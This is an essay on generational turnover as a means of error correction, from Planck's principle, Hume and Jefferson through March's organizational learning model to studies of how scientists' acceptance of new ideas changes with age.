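# Generational turnover as error correction in human institutions and AI lineages

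## The idea that death renews institutions, 1748 to 1965

Planck's principle, named after the German physicist Max Planck, is the claim that a new scientific truth prevails not by winning over the scientists who reject it but because "its opponents eventually die" and their successors have known it from the start. The quotation comes from Planck's *Scientific Autobiography and Other Papers* (1949), translated by Frank Gaynor. People usually paraphrase the principle as "science advances one funeral at a time".

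The German original is more guarded. Planck used the verb *pflegen*, which marks how things usually go, and wrote that the opponents *allmählich aussterben*, gradually die out. In a parallel passage he wrote of a great new scientific *idea*, where the better-known sentence has *truth*, and said that a Saul very rarely becomes a Paul. If an idea's opponents die and students learn it from the outset, it will prevail whether it is true or false. The word *truth* in the better-known sentence presupposes that what the students learn is right.

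Planck was writing about physics, but philosophers had been asking since the eighteenth century what would happen to governments, laws and customs if people died all at once, or sooner, or never. The question now also applies to lines of AI models, whose makers can keep, copy or delete a predecessor. Turnover is the replacement of an institution's members, or of a line's AI models, by new ones. A cohort is a group of people who were born, or entered a field, at about the same time; the encyclopedia entry *Cohort Change* gives new graduate students and new employees as examples. Cohort replacement is the change in a population's average view caused by older cohorts leaving and newer ones entering, without any individual changing their mind.

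Schooling shows cohort replacement clearly because few adults go back to school. *Demographic Metabolism at Work* (Striessnig and Lutz, 2016) reports that in Singapore in 1960, most women over 20 had never attended school. Thirty years later, people under 40 had close to universal secondary education, while those over 50 still had very little. The country had become far better educated, mostly without individual adults getting more schooling.

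### The arithmetic of replacement

Take an institution of constant size. Let x(t) be the share of its members who hold a new view after t years, and x0 the share at the start. Each year a share d of the members leaves, whatever they believe, and newcomers fill their places. A share p of the newcomers holds the new view. Nobody changes their mind. Next year's share is then

x(t+1) = (1 - d) x(t) + d p

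Subtracting p from both sides shows that the distance between the group and its newcomers shrinks by the factor (1 - d) every year. After t years, therefore,

x(t) = p + (x0 - p)(1 - d)^t

The term (1 - d)^t is the share of the original members still in place. A fraction x0 of them still hold the new view, as at the start, and a fraction p of the replacements hold it.

With an average career of 40 years, d, the share of members replaced each year, is 2.5 percent. Suppose that 10 percent of members accept a new theory at the start and 90 percent of newcomers do. Then 28 percent of the group accepts it after ten years, half after about 27, and 61 percent after 40. The time it takes to close half the gap between the group and the newcomers, here about 27 years, depends only on d. If careers lasted twice as long, d would be 1.25 percent and closing half the gap would take about 55 years. The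 model assumes that members leave at random. If the longest-serving member always left first, a group with 40-year careers would replace all its members in 40 years and close half the gap in 20. In real institutions older members are more likely to leave but don't always leave first, so the time is probably between 20 and 27 years.

In the reverse case, where 90 percent of members and 10 percent of newcomers hold a true belief, the belief loses its majority after about 27 years, and 39 percent of members hold it after 40. Under the formula, the group moves towards whatever the newcomers believe, at the same speed whether that belief is true or false.

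The effect of turnover therefore depends heavily on what determines p. In the simplest case, newcomers copy the people they join. Then p equals x(t), the two terms cancel, and the share holding the true view stays the same however many members are replaced. In a mixed case, a share a of the newcomers judge the evidence for themselves, a share q of those reach the true view, and the other newcomers copy. The group's share then moves towards q, and the gap between the two shrinks each year by the fraction d times a. If half the newcomers copy, turnover works at half speed, as if careers were twice as long. If newcomers have worse evidence than their elders had, q lies below the present share and turnover lowers that share.

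Turnover corrects an error only if newcomers hold the true view more often than the people they replace. This can happen through luck or fashion, but it happens dependably only when newcomers have learned from better evidence. Without better evidence, turnover may change the prevailing view, but there are no grounds for calling that change a correction.

### Hume's silkworms and Jefferson's nineteen years

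The oldest relevant text, David Hume's *Of the Original Contract* (1748), uses death to argue for stability. Hume attacks the theory that every lawful government rests on the consent of its subjects. He argues that an ancient contract cannot bind people now alive unless fathers' consent binds their children for ever, which the theory's own supporters would not admit. He then considers what it would take for each generation to give real consent. If one human generation died out entirely before the next arrived, as with silkworms and butterflies, the new generation might choose its own form of government without regard to its ancestors, provided it had enough sense to choose.

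But human generations overlap. Hume described "one man every hour going out of the world, another coming into it". Because people die one at a time, newcomers are always few and surrounded by people who already know the rules. Hume concluded that for the sake of stable government "the new brood" should keep close to the path of their fathers. In the terms of the model, nearly all newcomers copy. He accepted that every institution must take in some innovations, and thought it fortunate when the enlightened spirit of an age steers them towards reason and liberty, but he distrusted violent ones. He thought those under Henry VIII and Charles I had turned out well, but the first had caused disorders for a long time and the second would mean anarchy if taken as a precedent.

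Forty-one years later, Thomas Jefferson used nearly the same thought experiment to reach the opposite conclusion. In his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, dated 6 September 1789, he argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and enjoy its yield without owning it outright, and that the dead have no powers or rights over it. He concluded that no one has a natural right to burden land beyond their own lifetime, since a man who could do so might consume the yield of several generations to come. Jefferson argued that what is true of each member of a society is true of all of them together.

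To make the idea exact, Jefferson imagined a whole generation born on one day, coming of age together at 21, and dying together 34 years later. At 21 its members may bind themselves for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for a single year. The next generation then receives the earth free of its predecessors' debts. In a real population, with births and deaths every day, the limit stays constant, and any law or debt lasts until a majority of the adults alive when it was made have died.

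Jefferson worked out that term from a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon, which listed 23,994 deaths by age. He supposed a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and live to the ages in the table. It would always contain 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 would be over 21, and 10,675 would reach that age each year. Half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. Since the number of adults stays constant, people who came of age after a law was made would by then become the majority of adults living under it. The replacement formula gives a similar figure. With 10,675 entrants to 348,417 adults, about 3.1 percent of the adult population turns over each year, so half the original members would be gone in about 22 years. Buffon's table gives a shorter time because older adults are more likely to die.

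On this reasoning, no nation can validly extend a debt beyond 19 years, and every constitution and law expires after that time. Enforcing one for longer is "an act of force and not of right". Jefferson anticipated the objection that a living generation is already free because it can repeal whatever it dislikes. He replied that repeal would be equivalent to automatic expiry only if the will of the majority could always get through, and that it cannot. The people cannot assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture the councils, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal has to pass a series of checks. A law that lapses by itself is therefore easier to get rid of than one that must be repealed. He wanted the principle to govern public borrowing, where it would also restrain the spirit of war, and proposed that copyrights and patents should run for 19 years instead of 14.

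In Jefferson's account, renewal works by removing the earlier generation's power, but his letter shows that death alone does not do this, because laws stay in force after the lawmakers die. An institution whose members have all changed may still run on the first members' rules, so those rules also need an expiry date. Jefferson's argument concerns what each generation has a right to do, and gives no reason to think that a later generation knows better. He did hope that expiring laws would keep Europe's "contagious and ruinous errors" out of the new government, but they would also leave a nation free to drop its predecessors' discoveries.

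Madison's reply addressed that weak point. In a passage that *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes, he wrote that living people have a title to the earth only in its natural state. He argued that the dead have improved it, and that those who benefit from the improvements have an obligation they can meet only by carrying out the wishes the dead attached to them. Madison was thinking of property and debt, but the same objection applies to knowledge, much of which comes from people who are now dead.

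### Comte and Mannheim on people who live too long

In the first half of the nineteenth century, the French philosopher Auguste Comte considered how changing the length of life, rather than the timing of death as Hume and Jefferson had, would affect progress. According to the sociologist Karl Mannheim's summary in *The Problem of Generations* (1927), Comte argued that longer lives would slow progress because the older generation would restrain it for longer, while lives shorter by a half or a quarter would speed it up. But Comte also thought that too quick a succession of generations might lead to shallowness, since no one would live long enough to exhaust the possibilities of a life. He believed the existing human lifespan, with a generation of about thirty years, suited the human organism.

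The replacement formula supports Comte's claim about speed, since doubling the length of careers doubles the time a change needs. But Comte assumed that the change would be progress, with the old slowing it and the young driving it. Mannheim thought this psychology too schematic and complained that the French school made parents a conservative force by definition. He did adopt a distinction from François Mentré, a later member of that school. Mentré held that the rhythm of generations shows much more clearly in free groupings, such as salons and literary circles, than in institutions, which lay down lasting patterns of behaviour and so keep a new generation from showing its originality.

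Mannheim's own contribution was to ask what a society would be like if one generation lived for ever and none followed it. In actual societies, by contrast, new participants keep arriving and old ones keep leaving, each generation sees only a limited stretch of history, and the culture has to be handed on continually. Mannheim deliberately left out physical and mental ageing, so the problem with his immortals is that they encountered their culture as newcomers only once.

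Mannheim used the term "fresh contact" for what a society of immortals would lack. People who meet something for the first time approach it from a different distance, and take it up and develop it differently. Adults have such contacts when they emigrate, move from the countryside to a town or rise in social class, which often changes them visibly. Mannheim judged the contact of people born into a culture potentially much more radical, because they have no earlier outlook for the new one to displace. Without such newcomers, an established social pattern would probably continue indefinitely. He allowed that immortals could renew their society without new generations if their minds were elastic enough to start afresh whenever circumstances changed. His case for turnover is therefore weaker the more easily individuals can change their outlook.

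The second mechanism is forgetting. Mannheim held that only knowledge gained in real situations truly stays with people, but that it also limits them as they age, because being old means above all having a framework of usable experience in which every new event already has a place. Early impressions matter most because people interpret later experience in relation to them, even when they spend their lives rejecting them. As a sign of when this foundation becomes fixed, he cited the linguist Antoine Meillet's finding that a person's spoken language does not change after the age of 25. If people were immortal, they would interpret everything in relation to mankind's earliest experiences. The death of the old lets a society forget what is no longer useful, and a society of immortals would need another way to forget.

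Mannheim also recognized that a culture always loses some of its accumulated possessions when new people arrive. Their arrival makes a new selection from the rest possible, but he insisted that this selection need not be better. In a long footnote he wrote that nothing is more false than the common assumption that the young are progressive and the old conservative, and he cited the German student associations of his day, parts of which were less progressive than the old liberals. In his view, youth enables people to re-orient whatever movement they join, and their position in society decides which movement that is. This is the model's distinction between correction and mere change, expressed in terms of politics instead of evidence.

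### Planck, Kuhn and Ryder

Mannheim argued that teachers and pupils never fully share an outlook, because each generation forms its own against different opponents, but he exempted the exact sciences. That exemption looks odd beside Planck's sentence, written some twenty years later, which is about physics. In the autobiography, the sentence follows his account of a dispute in the 1890s over energetics, a doctrine that tried to rebuild physics on energy and do without atoms. Planck had found it impossible to get a hearing against authorities such as the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist Ernst Mach. The lesson he drew involves two mechanisms. Death removes people whose standing lets them block an idea, which is close to Jefferson's concern, and students meet the idea without already holding a rival one, which is Mannheim's fresh contact. The case supports the generalisation only weakly,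 since Ostwald changed his mind and had accepted atoms by 1909 because of new experiments.

*Innovation by Displacement* (2025), a study of the idea's origins, names Planck as its source and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn as the writer who popularised it, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn distinguished normal science, in which researchers solve problems within a framework they all accept, from revolutionary science, in which anomalies accumulate until a new framework, or paradigm, replaces the old one. He quoted Planck next to Charles Darwin, who had also put his hopes in young naturalists.

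Kuhn reinterpreted the observation, which earlier readers had taken as evidence that scientists are only human and cannot always admit a mistake. He argued that proof could not show the resisters to be mistaken. A scientist who has built a career inside a paradigm trusts it to solve its remaining problems, and normal science could not function without that trust. Kuhn also thought that persuasion brings about most of a change of paradigm, as scientists convert a few at a time, and that the deaths of the last holdouts complete it. If he was right that no neutral proof decides between paradigms, then "correction" is a doubtful word for what turnover does when paradigms change, and Planck's second noun, *idea*, is safer.

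*Social Effects in Science* (2009), which cites Kuhn on this point, presents a computer model that restores a role for evidence. Its simulated scientists influence one another's opinions and tend to become extremely confident, after which they hardly change their minds. The simulations began with only 1 percent of the scientists in favour of the new theory, then replaced some scientists with newcomers who held less extreme opinions. This helped the new theory spread, but only if the scientists who ran experiments trusted their own results enough. The simulation is not evidence of how real scientists behave, but its condition closely resembles the one in the arithmetic above. In both, replacement favours the better theory when some members base their views on evidence and not on their colleagues' opinions.

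The demographer Norman Ryder turned the old speculation into a research programme. His 1965 article *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* presents each year's new cohort as both a possible threat to a society's stability and an opportunity for it to transform. He called the massive replacement of people through births, lives and deaths "demographic metabolism". He argued that people become set in their ways, that the constant arrival of new people compensates for this, and that a society of immortals would be like "a stagnant pond".

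Ryder defined a cohort as the individuals in a population who experienced the same event within the same interval, which Striessnig and Lutz describe as the standard textbook definition. The event is usually birth, but it may be marriage or entry into an organisation. Ryder's approach treats any departure from an organisation, including resignation or retirement, as a death so far as the organisation is concerned. In his account, successive cohorts differ because the content of schooling changes, because young people shape one another, and because each cohort lives through its own stretch of history. These reasons all concern what newcomers learn, which the formula calls p, and none requires that the lessons be sound. Ryder wrote that metabolism makes change possible, perhaps likely, but that "it does not guarantee that the change is beneficial".

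In private notes of the 1970s, Ryder separated two processes that a trend in averages combines. He called change through the replacement of people social metabolism, and change within people social mutation. His 1965 article relied heavily on social metabolism. Striessnig and Lutz, building on a theory that Lutz published in 2013, also allowed for people moving between groups during their lives, in which case immortality need not lead to stagnation. How much each process contributes depends on the characteristic in question, so it has to be measured. Researchers began measuring it for scientists and their theories in 1978.

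## Groups whose members are replaced: an experiment of 1961 and a model of 1991

In whole populations like those Ryder studied, people learn, change their minds, leave and die at the same time, so it is hard to study replacement by itself. The psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell did so in a laboratory in 1961 by planting a false belief in a small group, then repeatedly replacing members to see how long the belief would last. In 1991 the organisation theorist James March built a computer model of a similar process, in which he could set the rate of replacement.

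### A planted error in a dark room

Jacobs and Campbell used an optical illusion in which a small, still point of light in a completely dark room seems to move, because the eye has nothing to compare its position with. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif had used it in the 1930s to study how groups form norms. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), observers pressed a key when the light seemed to start moving, watched it for two more seconds and said how many inches it had travelled. Each group that judged together settled on its own range of estimates and a standard within it. Sherif's *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* (1937) adds that people kept their group's standard when they later judged alone.

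Jacobs and Campbell tested what happens to such a standard when the people who set it leave. Baum, Richerson and colleagues describe the experiment in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*. Most members of the first group were confederates, who secretly worked for the experimenters and announced exaggerated distances. The naive members went along with them. The experimenters then replaced the members one at a time with new naive people, starting with the confederates. The estimates gradually shrank to the normal level, but some of the exaggeration lasted for several replacements after the last confederate left, and by then people who had never met a confederate were repeating it.

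The exaggeration persisted because each newcomer heard the others' estimates, and it decayed because each newcomer also looked at the light. Suppose a group has three confederates and one naive person, on a scale where the planted exaggeration is 100 and the normal estimate is 0. Each naive person gives 80 percent of the weight to the average of the others' estimates and 20 percent to what they see, and then keeps the resulting estimate. The group's average is about 70 when the last confederate leaves and 46 after four more replacements. If newcomers gave half the weight to what they saw, the average would be 36 when the last confederate left. If they gave it no weight, the average would stay at 100 however many people the experimenters replaced. The weights are invented, but the pattern is the same as in the replacement formula, where copying by newcomers slows or stops the change.

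The light never moved, so the normal estimate was also wrong. Replacing the group's members removed the error that the confederates had planted, but not the illusion of movement, which everyone sees. Turnover cannot remove a mistake that every newcomer makes independently.

The overlap between members matters too. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, a review of methods, contrasts replacement experiments with linear transmission chains. In a typical chain, each participant learns from a single predecessor and the two never work together, so information passes only from earlier participants to later ones. This is close to the case of Hume's silkworms, whose generations do not overlap. In a typical replacement experiment, a newcomer learns from several people at once, and they can also learn from the newcomer.

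Baum and colleagues used the design to study a choice between paid tasks. Their 278 students worked in groups of four, and every twelve minutes a new member replaced the longest-serving one. Before each turn the group had to agree on a red or a blue anagram. Solving a red one paid each member 10 cents, while solving a blue one paid 25 cents but was followed by a compulsory pause. Since an anagram took about a minute, red earned about 10 cents a minute, while blue earned about 12.5 with a one-minute pause, 8.3 with a two-minute pause and 6.3 with a three-minute pause.

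With the three-minute pause, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation, after three replacements. With the two-minute pause, most groups leaned towards red, but two later swung far towards blue. With the one-minute pause, when blue was the better choice, groups preferred it only weakly and their preference often changed. The tradition was firmest where the gap in earnings was widest. Smaller gaps were hard to notice because solving times varied widely. However, all eighteen groups had turnover, so the experiment can't separate the effect of new members from ordinary learning by those who stayed.

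### March's model of an organisation

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, examined the balance between exploration, or trying new possibilities, and exploitation, or refining and using what an organisation already knows. Exploitation brings quicker and more certain returns, so organisations that learn from experience tend to drift towards it. March argued that this can leave them stuck with second-rate beliefs, and he considered turnover as one remedy.

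The model has a reality, 50 members and an organisational code, which stands for the rules, procedures and accepted opinions that the organisation teaches. Reality consists of 30 yes-or-no questions, each with a true answer of 1 or -1 set at random with equal odds. On every question a member believes 1, -1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion. Members start with random beliefs, and the code starts with no opinions. Four rates govern what happens in each period.

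| Rate | What it sets | Values in March's turnover runs |
|---|---|---|
| p1, socialisation | the chance that a member adopts the code's answer to a question on which they differ | one low value and 0.9 in a stable world, 0.5 in a changing one |
| p2, learning by the code | how readily the code takes up the view of better-informed members | 0.5 |
| p3, turnover | the chance that a member leaves and a recruit with random beliefs arrives | 0 to 1 in a stable world, 0 or 0.1 in a changing one |
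| p4, turbulence | the chance that the true answer to a question flips | 0 in a stable world, 0.02 in a changing one |

The code changes in response to the members who are right on more questions than it is, whom March calls the superior group. If k more of them disagree with the code on a question than agree with it, the code keeps its answer with probability (1 - p2)^k and otherwise switches to the group's majority view. Members never influence one another directly, and neither they nor the code ever observe reality, which affects their beliefs only by determining who belongs to the superior group. March therefore assumes that an organisation can tell which of its members know more than its code.

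March defines knowledge as the proportion of reality that the code, or the average member, has right. In the runs with a changing world, however, a score of zero means no better than chance. That fits the measure in Rodan's later extension of the model, *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (2005), which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by the number of questions.

### One round by hand

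In a simple example, an organisation has four members and five questions, and the true answer to every question is yes. The code's answers are yes, yes, yes, no, no, and all four members have come to agree with it. No member has more correct answers than the code, so the superior group is empty and, without turnover, both errors are permanent.

Now one member leaves, and the recruit believes yes, no, yes, yes, yes. The recruit has four answers right to the code's three, and so forms a superior group of one. The recruit and the code differ on the second, fourth and fifth questions, and k is 1 on each. With p2 at 0.5, each of those three entries in the code has an even chance of switching. The code may gain any of the recruit's correct answers on the fourth and fifth questions and the recruit's mistake on the second. On average, the code goes from 3 right answers to 3.5.

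The recruit also learns from the code in the same round. With p1 also at 0.5, each of the recruit's three deviating answers has an even chance of changing to the code's, so the recruit goes on average from 4 right answers to 3.5. On the fourth question, there is one chance in four that the recruit gives up the right answer and the code does not adopt it. The organisation then lacks the right answer until another recruit brings it back. The three older members, who agreed with the old code, begin to learn any new answers in the next round.

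Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, worked out how this race ends. Jo reduced reality to a single question and removed the "no opinion" option. Suppose that one member has the right answer while everyone else, including the code, has the wrong one, and that nobody leaves. Write p for the socialisation rate and q for the rate at which the code learns. In each period the code takes up the truth with probability q. With probability p(1 - q) it fails to, and the member gives the truth up. Otherwise the situation repeats. The truth therefore wins in the end with probability

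q / (p + q - pq)

With q at 0.5, this is 91 percent if p is 0.1, 67 percent if p is 0.5 and 53 percent if p is 0.9. An organisation that trains its members quickly has less time to learn from them.

Only about 4.5 percent of random recruits would do as well as the one above, with at least four of five answers right, and that proportion of correct answers becomes much rarer as the number of questions grows. If a code has 18 of 30 answers right, fewer than one recruit in a thousand will beat it on arrival, but about 12 percent will after one round of training at a socialisation rate of 0.9. By then recruits have adopted most of the code's correct answers, and a few still hold a correct answer that the code lacks. Newcomers in the model contribute most when they are partly trained.

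### Turnover in a stable world

With no turnover and no change in reality, the members and the code always converge on the same beliefs, some of them wrong, and then stop changing. March found that slow socialisation led to more knowledge at this end point, and that the best combination by far was a code that learned quickly from members who learned slowly. The slow learners held different beliefs long enough for the code to learn from them, but they gained less from this than their fast-learning colleagues did.

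Turnover is another way of keeping deviants in the organisation. March found that after 20 periods, moderate turnover had improved the code if socialisation was fast. If socialisation was slow, the organisation already had enough variety, and turnover only reduced the code's knowledge. The average knowledge of the members always fell as turnover rose, because members know more the longer they have served.

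March's recruits know less on average than the people they replace. He attributed the gain from turnover to their diversity. The code already contains what long-serving members know, whereas a newcomer's beliefs are sometimes both different and right. March also quoted the scientist Michael Polanyi, who believed that his ignorance of current physics had protected one of his theories from powerful but false objections.

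These results differ from what the replacement formula predicts because the formula assumes that nobody changes their mind. Under the formula, a group moves towards whatever its newcomers believe, so March's recruits, whose beliefs are random, would bring the organisation down to chance. In the model, everyone learns from a code that takes up beliefs only from people who have outperformed it. The better evidence comes from choosing whom to copy, and the recruits only supply variety to choose from. They would not help an organisation that could not tell good newcomers from bad ones.

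In Jo's version this one-way filter means that, as long as reality is stable and there is any turnover, the code will eventually become right and stay right. After that, the only members who are not right are recruits who have not yet learned the correct answer. For an organisation with a single member and p and q both at 0.5, the long-run chance that the member is right is 1/(1 + u), where u is the turnover rate. This chance is 99 percent when turnover is 1 percent per period, 91 percent at 10 percent and 67 percent at 50 percent. At 100 percent turnover the member is always a new recruit and is right half the time.

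According to the formula, very small rates of turnover give the best results, but only after a long time. At 1 percent per period, this tiny organisation waits on average 200 periods for a recruit who brings the right answer. This delay helps explain why March's and Rodan's results differ. March looked at period 20 and found that turnover did harm when socialisation was slow. Rodan ran each simulation for 200 periods and found that some turnover was always better than none, but too much was always harmful. In a stable world the best rate was around 1 percent per period. A period in these models has no fixed length, so neither this figure nor any other optimum can be converted into years of a career.

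### Turnover in a changing world

March's strongest result comes from runs in which each true answer had a 2 percent chance of flipping in every period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose to a moderate level, then fell to zero and fluctuated around it, because the members and the code had come to hold the same beliefs and could no longer learn that the answers had changed. At this rate of change, a fixed code loses half its advantage over chance about every 17 periods. When each member had a 10 percent chance of being replaced in each period, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge throughout.

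Jo's equations give an optimal rate of turnover for every level of turbulence, and that rate rises with turbulence. With p and q at 0.5, and a 1 percent chance per period that the true answer is redrawn, the best turnover is about 11 percent and the member is right 81 percent of the time. If the chance of a redraw is 10 percent, the best turnover is about 26 percent, but this only partly offsets the greater turbulence, and the member is right only 61 percent of the time.

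Rodan found that in the larger model, the best rate of turnover raised knowledge by an average of 8 percent in stable worlds and 42 percent in changing ones, compared with no turnover. These figures are presumably points on the knowledge scale rather than relative increases, since knowledge without turnover was zero in the changing worlds. Fast socialisation was no longer a problem once turnover was high enough, and it let the organisation withstand more turnover. The best turnover rate was about ten times higher with fast socialisation than with slow.

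Members who stay can also supply variety. In the model, Rodan let them experiment by replacing one of their own beliefs with a random one. The organisation kept learning in a changing world when they could do this on any question, but it learned little or nothing when they could do it only on questions where they had no belief or the code contained none. Members who could experiment on any question resemble the elastic-minded immortals that Mannheim imagined.

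### The costs, and how well the model has held up

March pointed out that the benefits and costs of turnover fall on different people. In a changing world, turnover favours members with long tenure, because they learn from a code that new arrivals keep up to date. He expected members to seek tenure for themselves while restricting it for others. The recruits in his model arrive with random beliefs, and he warned that turnover would be much less useful as a source of exploration if an organisation chose recruits who already resembled the code.

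Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models: Revisiting March's exploration–exploitation study*, rebuilt the model from the published description alone, and their graphs did not match March's. According to Chanda (2021), in *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary*, March then sent them the original program, which contained three features that the article had either omitted or described differently. When Chanda and Miller removed these features, March's theoretical findings became more pronounced. Rodan's replication could not have exposed the discrepancy because it was based on March's own program. Jo's simplified version gives the same qualitative results by a different method, which is good evidence that they follow from the stated rules.

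This does little to show whether the rules describe real organisations. Chanda mentions a 2018 study, written with two other co-authors, in which an important result of March's reversed when they allowed for a lower level of human capital. The model also treats its 30 questions as independent, so a member can be right about one and wrong about the next, whereas the parts of a scientific theory usually depend on one another.

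Neither March's model nor the dark-room experiment includes power. The confederates left when the experimenters told them to, and nobody in March's organisation can block a new idea as Planck's opponents did. Rodan's simulations of promotion come closer to Planck's situation. In them, the members who shape the code, whom Rodan calls the policy-making elite, could be promoted for length of service instead of knowledge. When only seniority counted, the organisation learned nothing, even in a stable world.

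March's model also leaves out reputation. A recruit can contradict the code without penalty, and a better answer can enter the code in the recruit's first round. Real newcomers usually have to build a record first. Rodan varied how much past performance counted towards a place in the elite. Learning declined as past performance counted for more, and stopped when it counted as much as current performance.

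Neither the 1961 experiment nor March's model involves skill that takes years to acquire. Estimating the movement of a light takes no training, and a belief in March's model passes from the code to a member in one step and at no cost. A 1983 experiment by Chester Insko and colleagues, described by Baum and colleagues, did involve a craft. Groups of four made and traded origami, and production rose over the generations even though a novice replaced one member about every 20 minutes. But origami is quick to learn, and three experienced members were always there to teach it. Rodan notes that training is expensive even for jobs that need only basic skills. *Training and Turnover in Organizations*, a 1994 simulation in which workers learn on the job and firms decide whether to train them, found that high turnover accompanied low output across the industry. The paper predicted that constant change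 would make the firms' decision harder still, because it cancels some of the benefit of training.

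## Whether older scientists resist new ideas: tests from 1978 to 2026

The replacement formula assumes that nobody changes their mind, whereas in March's model everybody learns. According to Planck's principle, scientists are closer to the first case. If older scientists accept a better theory about as readily as younger ones, a field can correct its errors without waiting for anyone to die. Otherwise, the length of careers limits how fast it can do so. The earliest tests compared the ages of scientists who accepted a winning theory early with the ages of those who accepted it late. More recent tests use databases of millions of papers to find out whether scientists cite older work, or do a different kind of work, as they age.

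### Who accepted Darwin, oxygen and moving continents

In 1978 the philosopher of science David Hull and two colleagues examined when British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published the *Origin of Species* in 1859. They found only weak support for Planck's claim. The small minority who held out after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than the scientists who had accepted the theory. But among the great majority who had accepted it by 1869, age in 1859 was unrelated to how quickly they did so. In 1995 Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Walker revisited the case. According to Fischer, in *Max Planck on innovation and age*, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on acceptance.

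If careers last 40 years, only about 22 percent of a profession turns over in a decade, so most of these conversions must have been changes of mind. This fits Kuhn's view that most of a change comes from persuasion.

Arthur Diamond, one of Hull's co-authors, later studied the reception of cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics in economic history. Peter Messeri studied the reception of plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's crust consists of large plates moving slowly over the mantle, and found evidence against Planck's claim. Geologists had assumed since the middle of the nineteenth century that the crust does not move sideways. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift met extreme hostility in the 1920s, and most earth scientists still rejected large sideways movements well into the 1960s. In 1966 and 1967, discoveries about the sea floor, the earth's magnetism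 and earthquakes convinced many of them. By the early 1970s the great majority had accepted plate tectonics.

Messeri's 1988 paper, *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories*, covers 96 North American earth scientists who did relevant research at the time. Messeri used their publications to identify the year each began doing research that assumed the crust moves. Only a few did so before 1966, and they were much more senior than their colleagues. Those who had switched by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. For those who switched in 1964, the difference was 23 years. Once opinion began to shift in 1966, the gap narrowed and then reversed, with new converts younger than the remaining sceptics.

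Messeri attributed this to changes in the risk of supporting a theory. While most of a field regards an idea as heresy, supporting it can damage a career, so senior scientists are more likely to do so because they can best withstand the damage. Once the idea has become respectable, supporting it carries little risk. Motives then matter more than position, and younger scientists move faster because they have less invested in the old theory.

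The history of chemistry had suggested this pattern before Messeri tested it on geologists. McCann studied papers written between 1760 and 1795 and found that younger authors used Lavoisier's oxygen theory more, but only after 1785. The first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. McCann also argued that the rising average age of British chemists slowed the theory's acceptance in Britain among scientists of all ages. If so, older scientists held on to their own opinions and also influenced what their younger colleagues believed.

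Planck's own dispute also fits the principle badly. Messeri calculated that Planck's view was generally accepted not much more than ten years after his first failures to get a hearing. Ostwald, a leader of the opposition, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win physicists over, was fourteen years older. Messeri concluded that scientists usually adopt even revolutionary ideas faster than one generation replaces another. Plate tectonics went from minority view to consensus in about five years. A field that replaces 2.5 percent of its members a year replaces 12 percent in that time.

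These studies share two weaknesses. Few geologists switched early, so the gaps of 19 and 23 years depend on a handful of careers. More seriously, the studies include only theories that were eventually accepted. If senior scientists completely suppressed a good idea, it would not appear in them. The studies also leave out new ideas that turned out to be wrong, which a scientist open to novelty might also have accepted early. They therefore measure willingness to adopt new ideas, which is good judgement only when the idea is right. Wegener's critics had reasonable objections, since the mechanism he proposed for moving the continents did not work. More case studies may not settle the matter. *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science* points out that a single case could in principle refute a general thesis but rarely does in practice, because people can object to its relevance, construction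 or execution.

Accepting a new idea is also different from coming up with one. Fischer cites work by the philosopher Brad Wray, who calls Planck's principle a myth and found that middle-aged scientists were the most likely to make revolutionary discoveries, at a mean age of 38.

### What scientists cite as they grow older

Publication databases cover far more people and include unsuccessful ideas, but they show what scientists write and cite, which is only indirect evidence of what they believe. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008), a study of professors in Quebec, found that from the age of 41, professors cited older literature as they aged. The paper treats this as a strong sign that older professors are further from the research front. But those who stayed active published most in their fifties and continued at about that level until retirement.

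Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analyzed the text of 20 million biomedical articles instead of their references. Papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. The papers most likely to do so had a young first author, who in biomedicine usually does most of the work, and an experienced last author, who usually runs the laboratory. Experienced scientists can therefore help newcomers try new ideas, which is possible only because generations overlap.

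Older scientists also help ideas spread. Cheng and Weinberg (2024), in *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, found that young scientists were more open to new ideas and mostly took them from other young scientists close to them in their professional network. Scientists further away in the network adopted the ideas of mid-career innovators most, because those innovators were more central. Overall, the ideas of mid-career scientists spread furthest. In simulations, making the innovators older slowed the adoption of important ideas about as much as making the potential adopters older.

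*Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (Cui, Lin and colleagues, *Science*, May 2026) is the largest study, covering 12.5 million scientists. The sample consists of people who published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020, according to *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer 2026). Cui and colleagues measured age from a scientist's first publication. They found that the average age of the papers a scientist cites rises by about one month for each year of their career. The paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before their own first publication, according to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site. By comparing preprints with the published versions, the team also found that older reviewers push authors towards older references.

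James Evans, one of the four authors, told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". Citation figures don't support the first half of that claim. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, an earlier manuscript by Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), reports that the average reference was eight years old at the start of a career and twelve years old after forty years. On average, a scientist who began in 1980 would have cited work from 1972 that year and work from 2008 in 2020, so the average reference moved forward 36 years in forty. Older scientists fall behind slowly, and they take in, or at least cite, most of what has happened since they started. The average may conceal a small set of favourite papers that never changes.

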